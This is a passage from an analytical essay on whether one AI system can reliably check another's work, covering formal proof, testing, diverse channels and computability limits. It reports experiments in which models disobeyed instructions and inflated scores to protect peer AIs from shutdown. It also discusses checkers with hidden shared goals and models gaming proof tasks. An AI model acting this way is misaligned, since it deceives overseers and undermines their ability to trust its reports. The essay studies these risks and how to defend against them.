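Experiments have begun to test whether models will shield one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, received tasks that could lead to another AI system being shut down. They were told only how that system had worked with them in the past, and nobody asked them to protect it. All eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect it. They did so more often when the other system had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99%.

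Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among the ways models protected others. Inflating a score is the behaviour closest to a false safety approval, since the checker gives work a better mark than it deserves. The experiments were artificial, though, because they put the other system's survival at stake and told the model about their past relationship. A pump reviewer would normally have no reason to think that rejecting a program would shut anything down. The 99% rate was also the highest, not a typical one.

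These results do not establish that the models share a goal. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". When later tests on four models replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose a job, the models protected the human to a similar extent. This favours the first explanation. It also suggests the simple precaution of not telling a checker how its verdict will affect the system it reviews.

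Some evidence also shows how related models could come to share a trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, which never mentioned cats. The second model sometimes became obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

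If this happens in ordinary training, removing suspicious text from one model's output might not stop a trait from reaching another model. Anthropic, for example, lists data generated by other models among the training material for Claude Mythos 5.1. But researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation on the GPT models.

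None of these experiments found a checker approving a dangerous design to serve a goal it shared with the design's author. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise found no long-term strategic deception, although the company acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could mislead its assessments. So far, researchers have measured the effects of preference and persuasion, but approval driven by shared aims remains only a possibility, though one that the pump's maker cannot rule out.

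### Training a checker to find faults

Defenders of AI checking can reply that developers choose what to reward. If a checker is rewarded for finding faults, favouring the author, trusting a confident note or protecting another model will reduce its reward. If training works as intended, the checker will also have a different aim from the model that wrote the program. A related idea is to set the two models against each other in a debate.

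This is a reasonable plan, but what the checker learns depends on which objections developers reward. Rewarding every objection would produce a checker that objects to everything. A better scheme would reward only objections that someone can confirm by running the program. Developers would also have to penalise false alarms, since the models in Shahriar and colleagues' study became more suspicious without getting better at telling good code from bad.

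Training against known problems may not carry over to new ones. Yin and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained to spot four kinds of bias in judges' verdicts. When it advised three judges about three new kinds of bias, the judges did worse than without it in five of the nine cases. The losses were small, at most 2.6 percentage points, and its advice about invented authority helped all three judges. Retraining it on the new kinds would probably help further, but developers can do that only after someone has identified them.

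To show that the training had worked, the pump's maker would need to test the checker on kinds of fault its training did not include. The checker should find more of these faults without a matching rise in false alarms, and it should identify the actual fault. It should wrongly accept its own model's programs about as often as equally faulty programs by others. Its verdict should stay the same when the maker changes the author's name or adds a confident note with no new information.

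The test would have to match the way the maker will use the checker. Khullar and colleagues found that a model's bias towards its own actions was strongest when it had really just produced them, and weak or absent when researchers supplied actions from elsewhere. A fixed set of faulty programs could therefore make a checker look more reliable than it will be when reviewing its own model's work.

Passing all these tests would be good evidence against preference and persuasion, but weaker evidence against a shared hidden goal. A checker with such a goal might report most faults and approve only the few that serve it, and the maker cannot plant those faults without knowing the goal. Researchers could instead give a writing model a known goal, train a checker from the same starting model, and count how often the checker reports faults that serve that goal. A high count would show that the checker's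 training can overcome that particular goal, but the maker would still have to argue that the result holds for goals nobody chose.

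## How verification differs from agreement

Bias, shared blind spots and hidden goals matter because the pump's maker is relying on a checker's judgement. The maker needs to rely on that judgement much less if the checker has to provide evidence that other people can check for themselves.

A verdict of agreement rests on who gave it. To know what three approvals are worth, the maker needs the checkers' false acceptance rates and the rate at which they fail together. A verified claim rests instead on evidence and a procedure for checking that evidence. Computer scientists call the evidence a certificate, which is different from the signed certificate that a regulator issues. If V(x, c) is the result of checking claim x against evidence c, the procedure is sound when:

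V(x, c) = accept, for any c whatsoever, only if x is true

"Any c whatsoever" includes evidence from a careless model, a model with a hidden goal, or a thousand models working together. A sound procedure may still reject a true claim because the evidence is incomplete, but this only delays the maker.

### Ten opinions and two factors

Suppose ten language models agree that 1,000,009 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. An eleventh model writes only 293 × 3,413. Anyone can check this by hand, since 300 × 3,413 is 1,023,900, and subtracting 7 × 3,413, which is 23,891, leaves 1,000,009.

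Suppose ten AI models classify 1,000,009 as not prime, and an eleventh gives its factors as 293 and 3,413. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, without knowing how often the eleventh model's answers are correct, what text it was trained on or how it found the factors. The ten models' answer is also correct, but their agreement would look the same if they had all repeated a mistake from a textbook. A good reputation can't replace the multiplication either, since the mathematician Leonhard Euler once listed 1,000,009 as a prime. Finding the factors of a number hundreds of digits long can be extremely hard, but a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second.

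Two factors are enough to prove that a number is composite because the claim is only that such factors exist. Similarly, one input that causes unsafe behavior is enough to prove that a pump program is unsafe, but the claim that the program is safe covers every possible input. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) makes the same distinction between testing, which shows that a bug exists, and formal proof, which is used to establish claims about all cases. Only an argument can support a claim about all cases, so the maker needs a reliable way to check arguments.

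### How a computer checks a proof

A machine-checked proof starts with a formal statement, which is the claim written in a language precise enough for a computer to process. Lean and Rocq are two widely used systems for writing and checking such proofs. For the dose screen, the statement might be that whatever number a wearer types, the program records that number as the dose.

The proof must cover every entry without going through them one at a time. Suppose the program reads the keys from left to right. It stores the digits so far as a whole number n, the count k of digits typed after the decimal point, and a note of whether the wearer has typed a point. The recorded dose is n/10ᵏ. The proof shows that the dose matches what the wearer has typed at every stage:

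- Before the wearer types anything, n and k are both 0, so the dose is 0.
- When the wearer types a decimal point, the program makes a note of it. The dose stays the same.
- When the wearer types a digit d before any point, n becomes 10n + d, just as typing 5 after 12 makes 125.
- When the wearer types a digit d after the point, n becomes 10n + d and k becomes k + 1. The new dose is (10n + d)/10ᵏ⁺¹ = n/10ᵏ + d/10ᵏ⁺¹, which puts d in the next decimal place.

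Every entry is a series of these keystrokes, so the statement holds for all entries, including ".2", even if nobody thought of that one. If the program ignores a decimal point typed first, the second line is false for that program, and no valid proof of the statement exists.

The last part is the kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a short list of logical rules. The author's name, a confident note or a reference to a safety standard doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof. Other software may help write the proof or expand it into elementary steps, but nobody has to trust that software, because the kernel checks the result.

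The proof can therefore come from a wholly untrusted source. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because if a model makes up nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The false acceptance rate that matters is that of the checker's kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine closely.

A proof can also be far too long for anyone to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, using 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. To rely on the result, a reader must understand the short final statement and trust Lean's kernel, but doesn't need to read the proof.

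An untrusted author can still try to cheat by proving an easier statement under the same name or by adding the desired conclusion as an assumption. Lean's comparator tool guards against both by checking that the finished theorem matches the one requested and rejecting unapproved assumptions. Axiom, a company that verifies cryptographic software, uses the comparator to stop its AI agents from gaming the task. A model might also exploit a bug in the kernel, and Keles notes that people now consider this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs.

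Relying on a proof also means trusting some things outside it. When the Ethereum Foundation described Lean proofs about part of a cryptographic system called SP1, it listed what had to be trusted, including the theorem statements, their assumptions, the formal model of the processor, and the tools that translated the code into Lean. A mistake in any of these could make a valid proof irrelevant to the real system.

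Formal proof is the strongest case in which one AI system can certify another's work. One model could write a pump's program and a second could prove a theorem about it. A proof accepted by the proof checker's kernel would be just as strong if the two models shared every blind spot, or even if they were the same model. A company would still have to sign the certificate and take responsibility for whether the theorem was the right one.

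### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Until recently, proofs about real software took too much work for most projects. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a company called Theorem carried out the project in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

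The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Each test has an entry point, where the input enters the library. The researchers turned each test's expected outcome into a formal statement, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. For 239 entry points, the proofs establish that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, causing a memory error or failing an assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code).

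No amount of fuzz testing could establish this. A test that tried a billion inputs a second for a century would not cover every eight-byte input. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. The proofs came to about 180 million lines.

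The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and the Linux operating system. The program in the model runs in a single thread and contains all the library code it needs. OpenNET points out that the guarantee doesn't cover faults caused by several threads running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, or malfunctioning hardware.

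The property is also narrow. A pump program could have this guarantee and still turn 0.2 units into 2, because recording the wrong dose is not a crash. Keles argues that people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Some of the project's other results cover more than crashes. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows the published standard for its format.

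Proving things about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, a large program that translates source code into the binary code a processor runs. A proof about the source code doesn't cover errors that the compiler introduces. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for working on binaries and presents a similar proof for x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. One model of the processor also works for programs written in many languages. Keles agrees that working on binaries helps but still considers the trusted part huge, since it includes formal descriptions of both the processor and Linux.

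Engineers have to check such descriptions against reality, often by testing. In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python programming language and a proof that it followed a formal description of Python. The proof could not show how closely that description matched Python as people use it. The researchers tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both Claude's interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known special cases.

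Outsiders can recheck a proof only if they have access to it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing selected materials, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to verify them. Outsiders must take Anthropic's word for any proof that stays private.

### Mathematics with and without checkable proofs

OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics papers contain both kinds of evidence. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers, all by an unreleased model, described progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* on the mathematics blog Xena Project (November 2026). The journalist Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) that OpenAI warned in its notes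 that results without such code might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error. A written proof is better than a bare verdict because any specialist can check it for mistakes, but specialists can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation. Ten models that read the same page could all miss it too. A proof checker would reject any step that depended on the wrong sign, no matter which model wrote it or how many others approved it.

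### Testing and very rare failures

Testing provides stronger evidence than opinion but weaker evidence than proof. Anyone can rerun a test, and the result doesn't depend on what the tester thinks of the program. If a test fails, something is wrong with the program or the test. If every test passes, the maker knows how the program handles those inputs and can estimate how often it will fail on others, provided the tests resemble real use.

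Testing can also find bugs in code that a proof doesn't cover. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib called lean-zip and proved in Lean that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. Testers then ran the program 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the application code, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), but they found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside the program.

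For very rare failures, the difficulty is time. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how much in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If failures happen at a constant average rate and the mean time between them is μ hours, the chance of a failure during T hours is:

p = 1 − e^(−T/μ), which is close to T/μ when p is small

Butler and Finelli considered a 10-hour flight with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion. This makes the mean time to failure, μ, equal to 10 billion hours. Running more copies at once shortens the test in proportion.

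| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If engineers saw no failures and wanted 99% confidence that the system met the target, they would need to test for about 4.6 times the average time between failures at the target rate, since e^(−4.6) is about 0.01.

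More modest targets are achievable. To be 99% confident that dangerous failures happen less than once in 10 million hours, the pump's maker would need about 46 million hours of testing without one, which 10,000 pumps could supply in just over six months. But the maker must restart the count whenever the software changes, unless it can show that the change doesn't matter.

Butler and Finelli also showed that using several versions of a program does not avoid the limit. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 flights would have a joint failure rate of one in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but the experiments with separately written programs do not support that assumption. Confirming independence by experiment would take as long as testing the whole system, because it would require watching for joint failures as rare as the target.

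### A complex system with a simple backup

Engineers can reach lower failure rates if one of the two parts is simple enough that it may have no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this idea from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be faultless, and its target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor on its own.

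Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The whole system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. This gives:

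P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The probability that A fails on a demand, p_A, can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, because B's imperfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a given demand. The failure probabilities of two complex programs can't be multiplied this way, because such programs tend to fail on the same hard demands.

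Suppose the pump has a complex dosing program and a simple cutoff that stops delivery if the dose exceeds what the wearer asked for. Tests show that the dosing program delivers too much on one request in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider this about the lowest rate realistic testing can support. If engineers estimate a 1% chance that the cutoff is imperfect, the chance of an overdose on any request is at most 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million.

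This figure averages two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the cutoff never lets an overdose through. In the remaining 1%, it may be useless, in which case overdoses happen once in 10,000 requests. Every pump of this model has the same cutoff, so its wearers are either all protected or possibly all unprotected.

The result depends on several conditions. "Perfect" means that the simple channel never has a critical failure in use. A valid proof doesn't guarantee this, because it may concern the wrong specification, but a machine-checked proof is still some of the best evidence for perfection, since it covers all cases equally. If anyone finds a fault in the channel, it can no longer be called perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole channel must then be replaced.

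The system also needs a safe state that either channel can bring about. A reactor can shut down safely, but an insulin pump that stops for long enough endangers its wearer. The bound covers only failures to stop, so engineers have to analyse needless stops separately. The Tandem Mobi recall, in which false blockage alarms suspended insulin, shows how harmful needless stops can be.

Finally, the two channels must have very little in common. If the cutoff gets the requested dose from the same screen as the dosing program, a dropped decimal point will defeat both at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement:

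P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance sets for such claims. The pump's figure then rises from one in a million to 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from C. Reducing the chance that the cutoff is imperfect from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total only to 10.1 in a million. The maker would do better to look for things that the two channels share.

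One AI system could write the complex channel, and another could prove the simple channel correct. The maker would then need p_A from tests and a defensible figure for p_B, but it would not need to know whether the two AI systems make the same mistakes when they review code. But if the same misunderstanding shaped both channels, it would belong in C.

### When identical outputs count as evidence

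In at least one case, agreement between two tools does verify something. The case involves an attack on compilers that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in 1984. Developers usually translate a new version of a compiler with an older version of itself. An attacker could alter the compiler's binary so that it adds a back door to certain programs. The altered binary could also recognise the compiler's own source code and add the attack to every new version. The source would look clean, and recompiling it would not remove the attack.

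David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) sets out a way to detect this. In the simplest case, a developer wants to know whether a compiler's binary matches its source:

1. The developer compiles the source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result is an intermediate compiler, whose binary code looks different but which should behave as the source prescribes.
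2. The developer uses the intermediate compiler to compile the same source again.
3. The developer compares this final binary with the suspect one, bit for bit.

If the suspect binary has no hidden attack, it was compiled from this source by a compiler that behaves as the source prescribes. The final binary was too, so the two files must be identical. If the suspect binary has an attack that the second compiler lacks, the final binary won't contain it and the files will differ. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large, widely used compiler, and a Lisp compiler with a planted attack.

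Agreement is strong evidence here because the outputs, unlike a one-word verdict, are long and must match exactly. Two compilers with unrelated faults would almost certainly produce different files, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though it could still have a common cause.

Wheeler's method still assumes some independence. The second compiler must not contain an attack that recognises this source and inserts the same hidden code. It may have other bugs, and even other back doors, as long as they don't affect this compilation. This is a much narrower requirement than expecting two checkers to make unrelated mistakes about everything. A developer can make a shared attack less likely by choosing a second compiler from a rival company, or one older than the compiler under test. If the same AI model had written both compilers, the developer would need some other reason to rule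 out a shared attack. The method also requires that no one has tampered with the computer or the comparison program, and that the same source always compiles to the same file.

The comparison also checks only whether the binary matches the source. If the pump program's source drops the decimal point, a compiler that hasn't been tampered with will reproduce that mistake in the binary.

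## Limits on what can be proved about an AI system

A machine-checked proof removes the need to trust its author, but it establishes only the statement it proves. Suppose an engineer proves that an insulin pump's software never delivers more than 25 units at once. Even if the proof is flawless, the pump could still kill a small child, for whom 25 units is far too much.

### What a proof about the world needs

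The engineer could correct the limit for children because it is a single number. A general-purpose AI system can't be corrected so simply, because there is no agreed formal definition of "safe" for one. For example, a developer might want to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and their circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could use a measurable substitute, but a capable system trained to satisfy it may do so in ways that are still harmful.

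A proof about outcomes also needs a model of the world. The claim that an insulin dosing system never orders more than 25 units concerns only the system's output, but proving that the wearer's blood sugar never falls dangerously low requires equations for how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar. The proof then holds only for patients the equations describe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to building AI systems: a safety specification, a world model, and a verifier that produces a certificate showing that the system meets the specification in that model. The certificate may be a proof or a sound upper limit on the chance of failure.

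The main argument for requiring proofs is that testing cannot give enough assurance for very capable systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also cannot easily rule out that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. A proof that covers every input would apply whether or not the system recognised a test.

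The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then:

P(the system meets the specification) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If its model of the patient is wrong at most once in 100,000 steps, the formula guarantees only a 35% chance of a safe year. Raising this to 99% requires an error rate of about one in ten million steps, and the maker would need evidence for that rate from outside the proof.

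The model can list what a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the proof must then show that the system is safe in every listed case. A proof about an insulin pump, for instance, could allow for the wearer skipping any meal without estimating how often that happens.

### The critics and the progress since 2024

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names two critiques as the most substantive. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification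 for decades. He is extremely sceptical that it will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good answer for the pump, because other researchers can compare a written model of blood sugar with patient records. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a harmful plan has to work only once and may need only a rough model, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

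The strength of each side's case depends on the setting. The proposal's near-term examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. One of its more ambitious examples is an AI system that diagnoses disease, which would require a world model that describes human physiology and its disorders. Even a narrow proof can fail if it leaves out the hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines running them.

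Progress since 2024 has been greatest on the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI could take over much of the specialised work of proving, and Claude's proofs about software libraries support this. But those proofs needed a model only of a computer, and most showed only that programs do not crash. Faster proving does not answer the critics' objections, which concern models of people and specifications of harm.

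AI systems could also help write specifications, for example by finding cases in which two proposed versions give different results. But if the same model writes both the specification and the program for a drug pump, it may leave children out of both. The proof that the program meets the specification would still succeed, so somebody who knows about children's doses has to read the specification.

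### Rice's theorem

Even with a perfect specification, no program can correctly check every other program against it. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953 for every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. Never delivering an overdose is a behavioural property, but having fewer than 1,000 lines is not, and a computer can check that by counting them.

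Suppose a program called Safe could examine any pump program and always report correctly whether it would ever deliver an overdose. Take any program M that has no connection to a pump, and write this pump program:

1. Run M.
2. When M finishes, deliver 100 units.

The new program delivers an overdose exactly if M finishes. Safe would therefore reveal whether M finishes, for any M at all.

Alan Turing had already proved that no program can always tell whether another program will finish on a given input. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads another program's text, works out whether that program would finish if given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would finish exactly if it did not finish, which is impossible. So the predicting program cannot exist, and neither can Safe, which could be used to build it.

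The argument works for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Some program G must differ in this property from a program that runs forever and does nothing. A program that runs M and then does what G does behaves like G if M finishes and like the endless program if M does not. Deciding whether this combined program has the property would therefore again decide whether M finishes.

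Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer, never approves an unsafe program and never rejects a safe one. A checker can always give an answer and never approve an unsafe program if it sometimes rejects safe ones. For example, it could reject every program containing a loop that might repeat without limit. Developers would then have to rewrite some safe programs until they passed.

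The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest example. A Turing machine is a very simple theoretical computer that follows a table of rules. No single procedure can decide, for every such machine, whether it eventually stops, but volunteers settled the question for all 181,385,789 five-state machines they needed to consider. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state case. The volunteers wrote different procedures for different families of machines, and 13 machines needed individual proofs. The proof checker Rocq, then called Coq, verified the whole result.

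Small programs can be very hard to analyse. One 25-state Turing machine stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so deciding whether it stops means settling a question about prime numbers that dates from 1742. A few six-state machines also seem to pose hard mathematical problems. An AI system with billions of learned numbers might contain something just as difficult, since nobody designed it to be easy to analyse. Even a long program can be easy to verify if engineers write it with a proof in mind.

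### Claims that superintelligence cannot be verified

Several papers use these theorems to argue that nobody can make advanced AI systems safe. In the best known, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any person, could run any program. They adapt the pump argument above, using a program that harms people once M finishes, and conclude that no procedure can decide whether such a system will do harm.

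The impossibility result depends largely on how containment is defined. The definition requires a control strategy to stop the system whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise. Rice's theorem implies that no strategy can do this for every program. But a strategy that also blocked some harmless actions might keep everyone safe, even though it would not count as containment.

A system that can run any program may also sit inside a simple one. Suppose an AI system chooses insulin doses through this program:

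1. Give the AI system one second to name a dose.
2. If it has not named a valid number by then, deliver nothing.
3. Otherwise, deliver that number or the prescribed maximum, whichever is smaller.

An engineer can prove that no single dose exceeds the maximum, whatever the AI system computes, provided the system has no other way to control the pump. The proof doesn't show whether the dose is appropriate. It also depends on the system having a single, narrow output that can be restricted, which a system that talks to people does not have. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that a system that only answers questions might still manipulate the person asking them. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't come from computability theory.

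*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that some programs can be verified even though no procedure can verify every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers need to verify only particular programs, and they could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary ones. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that such restrictions would make a system useless for problems like poverty and climate change, which may be true but does not follow from their theorem.

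Five-state Turing machines show how hard it can be to prove what even a small program will do. For years, no one could prove whether about 40 of them would ever halt, though volunteers have since solved every one.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may verify a fixed system at one moment. The pump's maker could require a new proof before each change and keep the dose-limiting program out of the AI system's reach. Gumbau Mezquita accurately classes such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, but a pump needs very little generality.

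The same paper argues that AI supervision cannot help, because only a general AI system could audit another, and the auditor would then need auditing too. This holds if auditing means deciding every question about the system's behaviour, but not if it means checking proofs. A proof checker's kernel can reject a bad proof from a far more capable model, and experts can examine the kernel, so the chain of auditors ends there. If no proof exists or none is found, the supervisor can refuse permission.

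Other results in this group support restricting the system more than they support giving up on proving it safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that developers should build safety into a system's architecture, including a guarantee that it always stops. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds that limits on evaluation and on the range of proposed changes can close the gap it identifies in verified self-improvement.

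*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The paper's definition of general intelligence requires a system to always match or exceed people. A system that declined to answer one question a person could answer would fail this definition without endangering anyone.

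### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A further limit applies to systems that use proofs to decide whether to trust other systems' proofs. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and axiomatisable if a computer can list its axioms. For a theory T, the notation T ⊢ P means that T proves the statement P, and □P is the statement, written in the language of arithmetic, that T proves P.

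Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, means that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic. If Con(T) stands for ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1, then:

If T is consistent, T ⊬ Con(T)

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

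If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

A theory T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T already proves P. This follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves that statement, written □P → P, and add the axiom ¬P to make a new theory, T′. Then T′ proves ¬□P, which means that T has no proof of P. But T has no proof of P exactly when adding ¬P to T causes no contradiction, so T′ has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent, and therefore T proves P.

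Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, worked out what this means for an AI system that approves its own successor. Suppose system A acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers handing an insulin pump over to a faster system, B, that follows the same rule with the same theory. A cannot work out every dose in advance, or it would not need B. It therefore needs a general proof that B's proofs are reliable, which means proving the following for every dose d:

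□Safe(d) → Safe(d)

Suppose AI systems A and B both reason in a formal theory T, and B gives a dose only if T proves it safe. To approve B for this reason, A must prove in T that if T proves a dose safe, the dose is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular dose only if T proves that dose safe. If T proved it for all doses, T would prove that lethal doses are safe. So A cannot approve B this way, even though B reasons exactly as A does.

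One AI system can approve another that uses a weaker theory, because a strong theory can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each system in a line of successors must then be able to prove less than the one before. This is a problem because developers usually want successors to be more capable.

### Two systems that certify each other

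Two AI systems might hope to avoid the problem by vouching for each other. Suppose one reasons in theory S and the other in theory T. Both theories are consistent and axiomatisable, and both include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose also that S ⊢ Con(T) and T ⊢ Con(S). If □ₛP means that S has a proof of P, then T can prove its own consistency in four steps:

1. The proof of Con(T) in S is a finite text that a computer can check, so T can prove that it exists: T ⊢ □ₛCon(T).
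2. If T were inconsistent, its proof of 0 = 1 would also be a finite text, and S could prove that it exists. T can prove this too: T ⊢ ¬Con(T) → □ₛ¬Con(T).
3. S would then prove both Con(T) and its opposite, which would make S inconsistent. So T ⊢ ¬Con(T) → ¬Con(S), or equivalently T ⊢ Con(S) → Con(T).
4. By assumption, T ⊢ Con(S). Therefore T ⊢ Con(T).

If two formal theories S and T are covered by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and each proves the other consistent, then T can prove its own consistency. The theorem rules this out for a consistent T, so two consistent theories of this kind cannot each prove the other consistent. Adding more theories doesn't help. If S proves T consistent, T proves U consistent and U proves S consistent, the same reasoning lets U prove its own consistency.

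A stronger formal theory can certify a weaker one by proving it consistent. The usual axioms of set theory prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but proving set theory consistent requires a theory that goes beyond it. However long the chain of theories, the others cannot prove that the strongest is consistent.

A certificate that a system issued for itself would be weak evidence even if Gödel's theorem allowed it. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Similarly, a checker that approves every program it reads would approve unsafe programs too.

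### Why certification seldom needs such a proof

Researchers have tried several ways around Löb's theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second system prove things but not act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief so that the obstacle does not arise.

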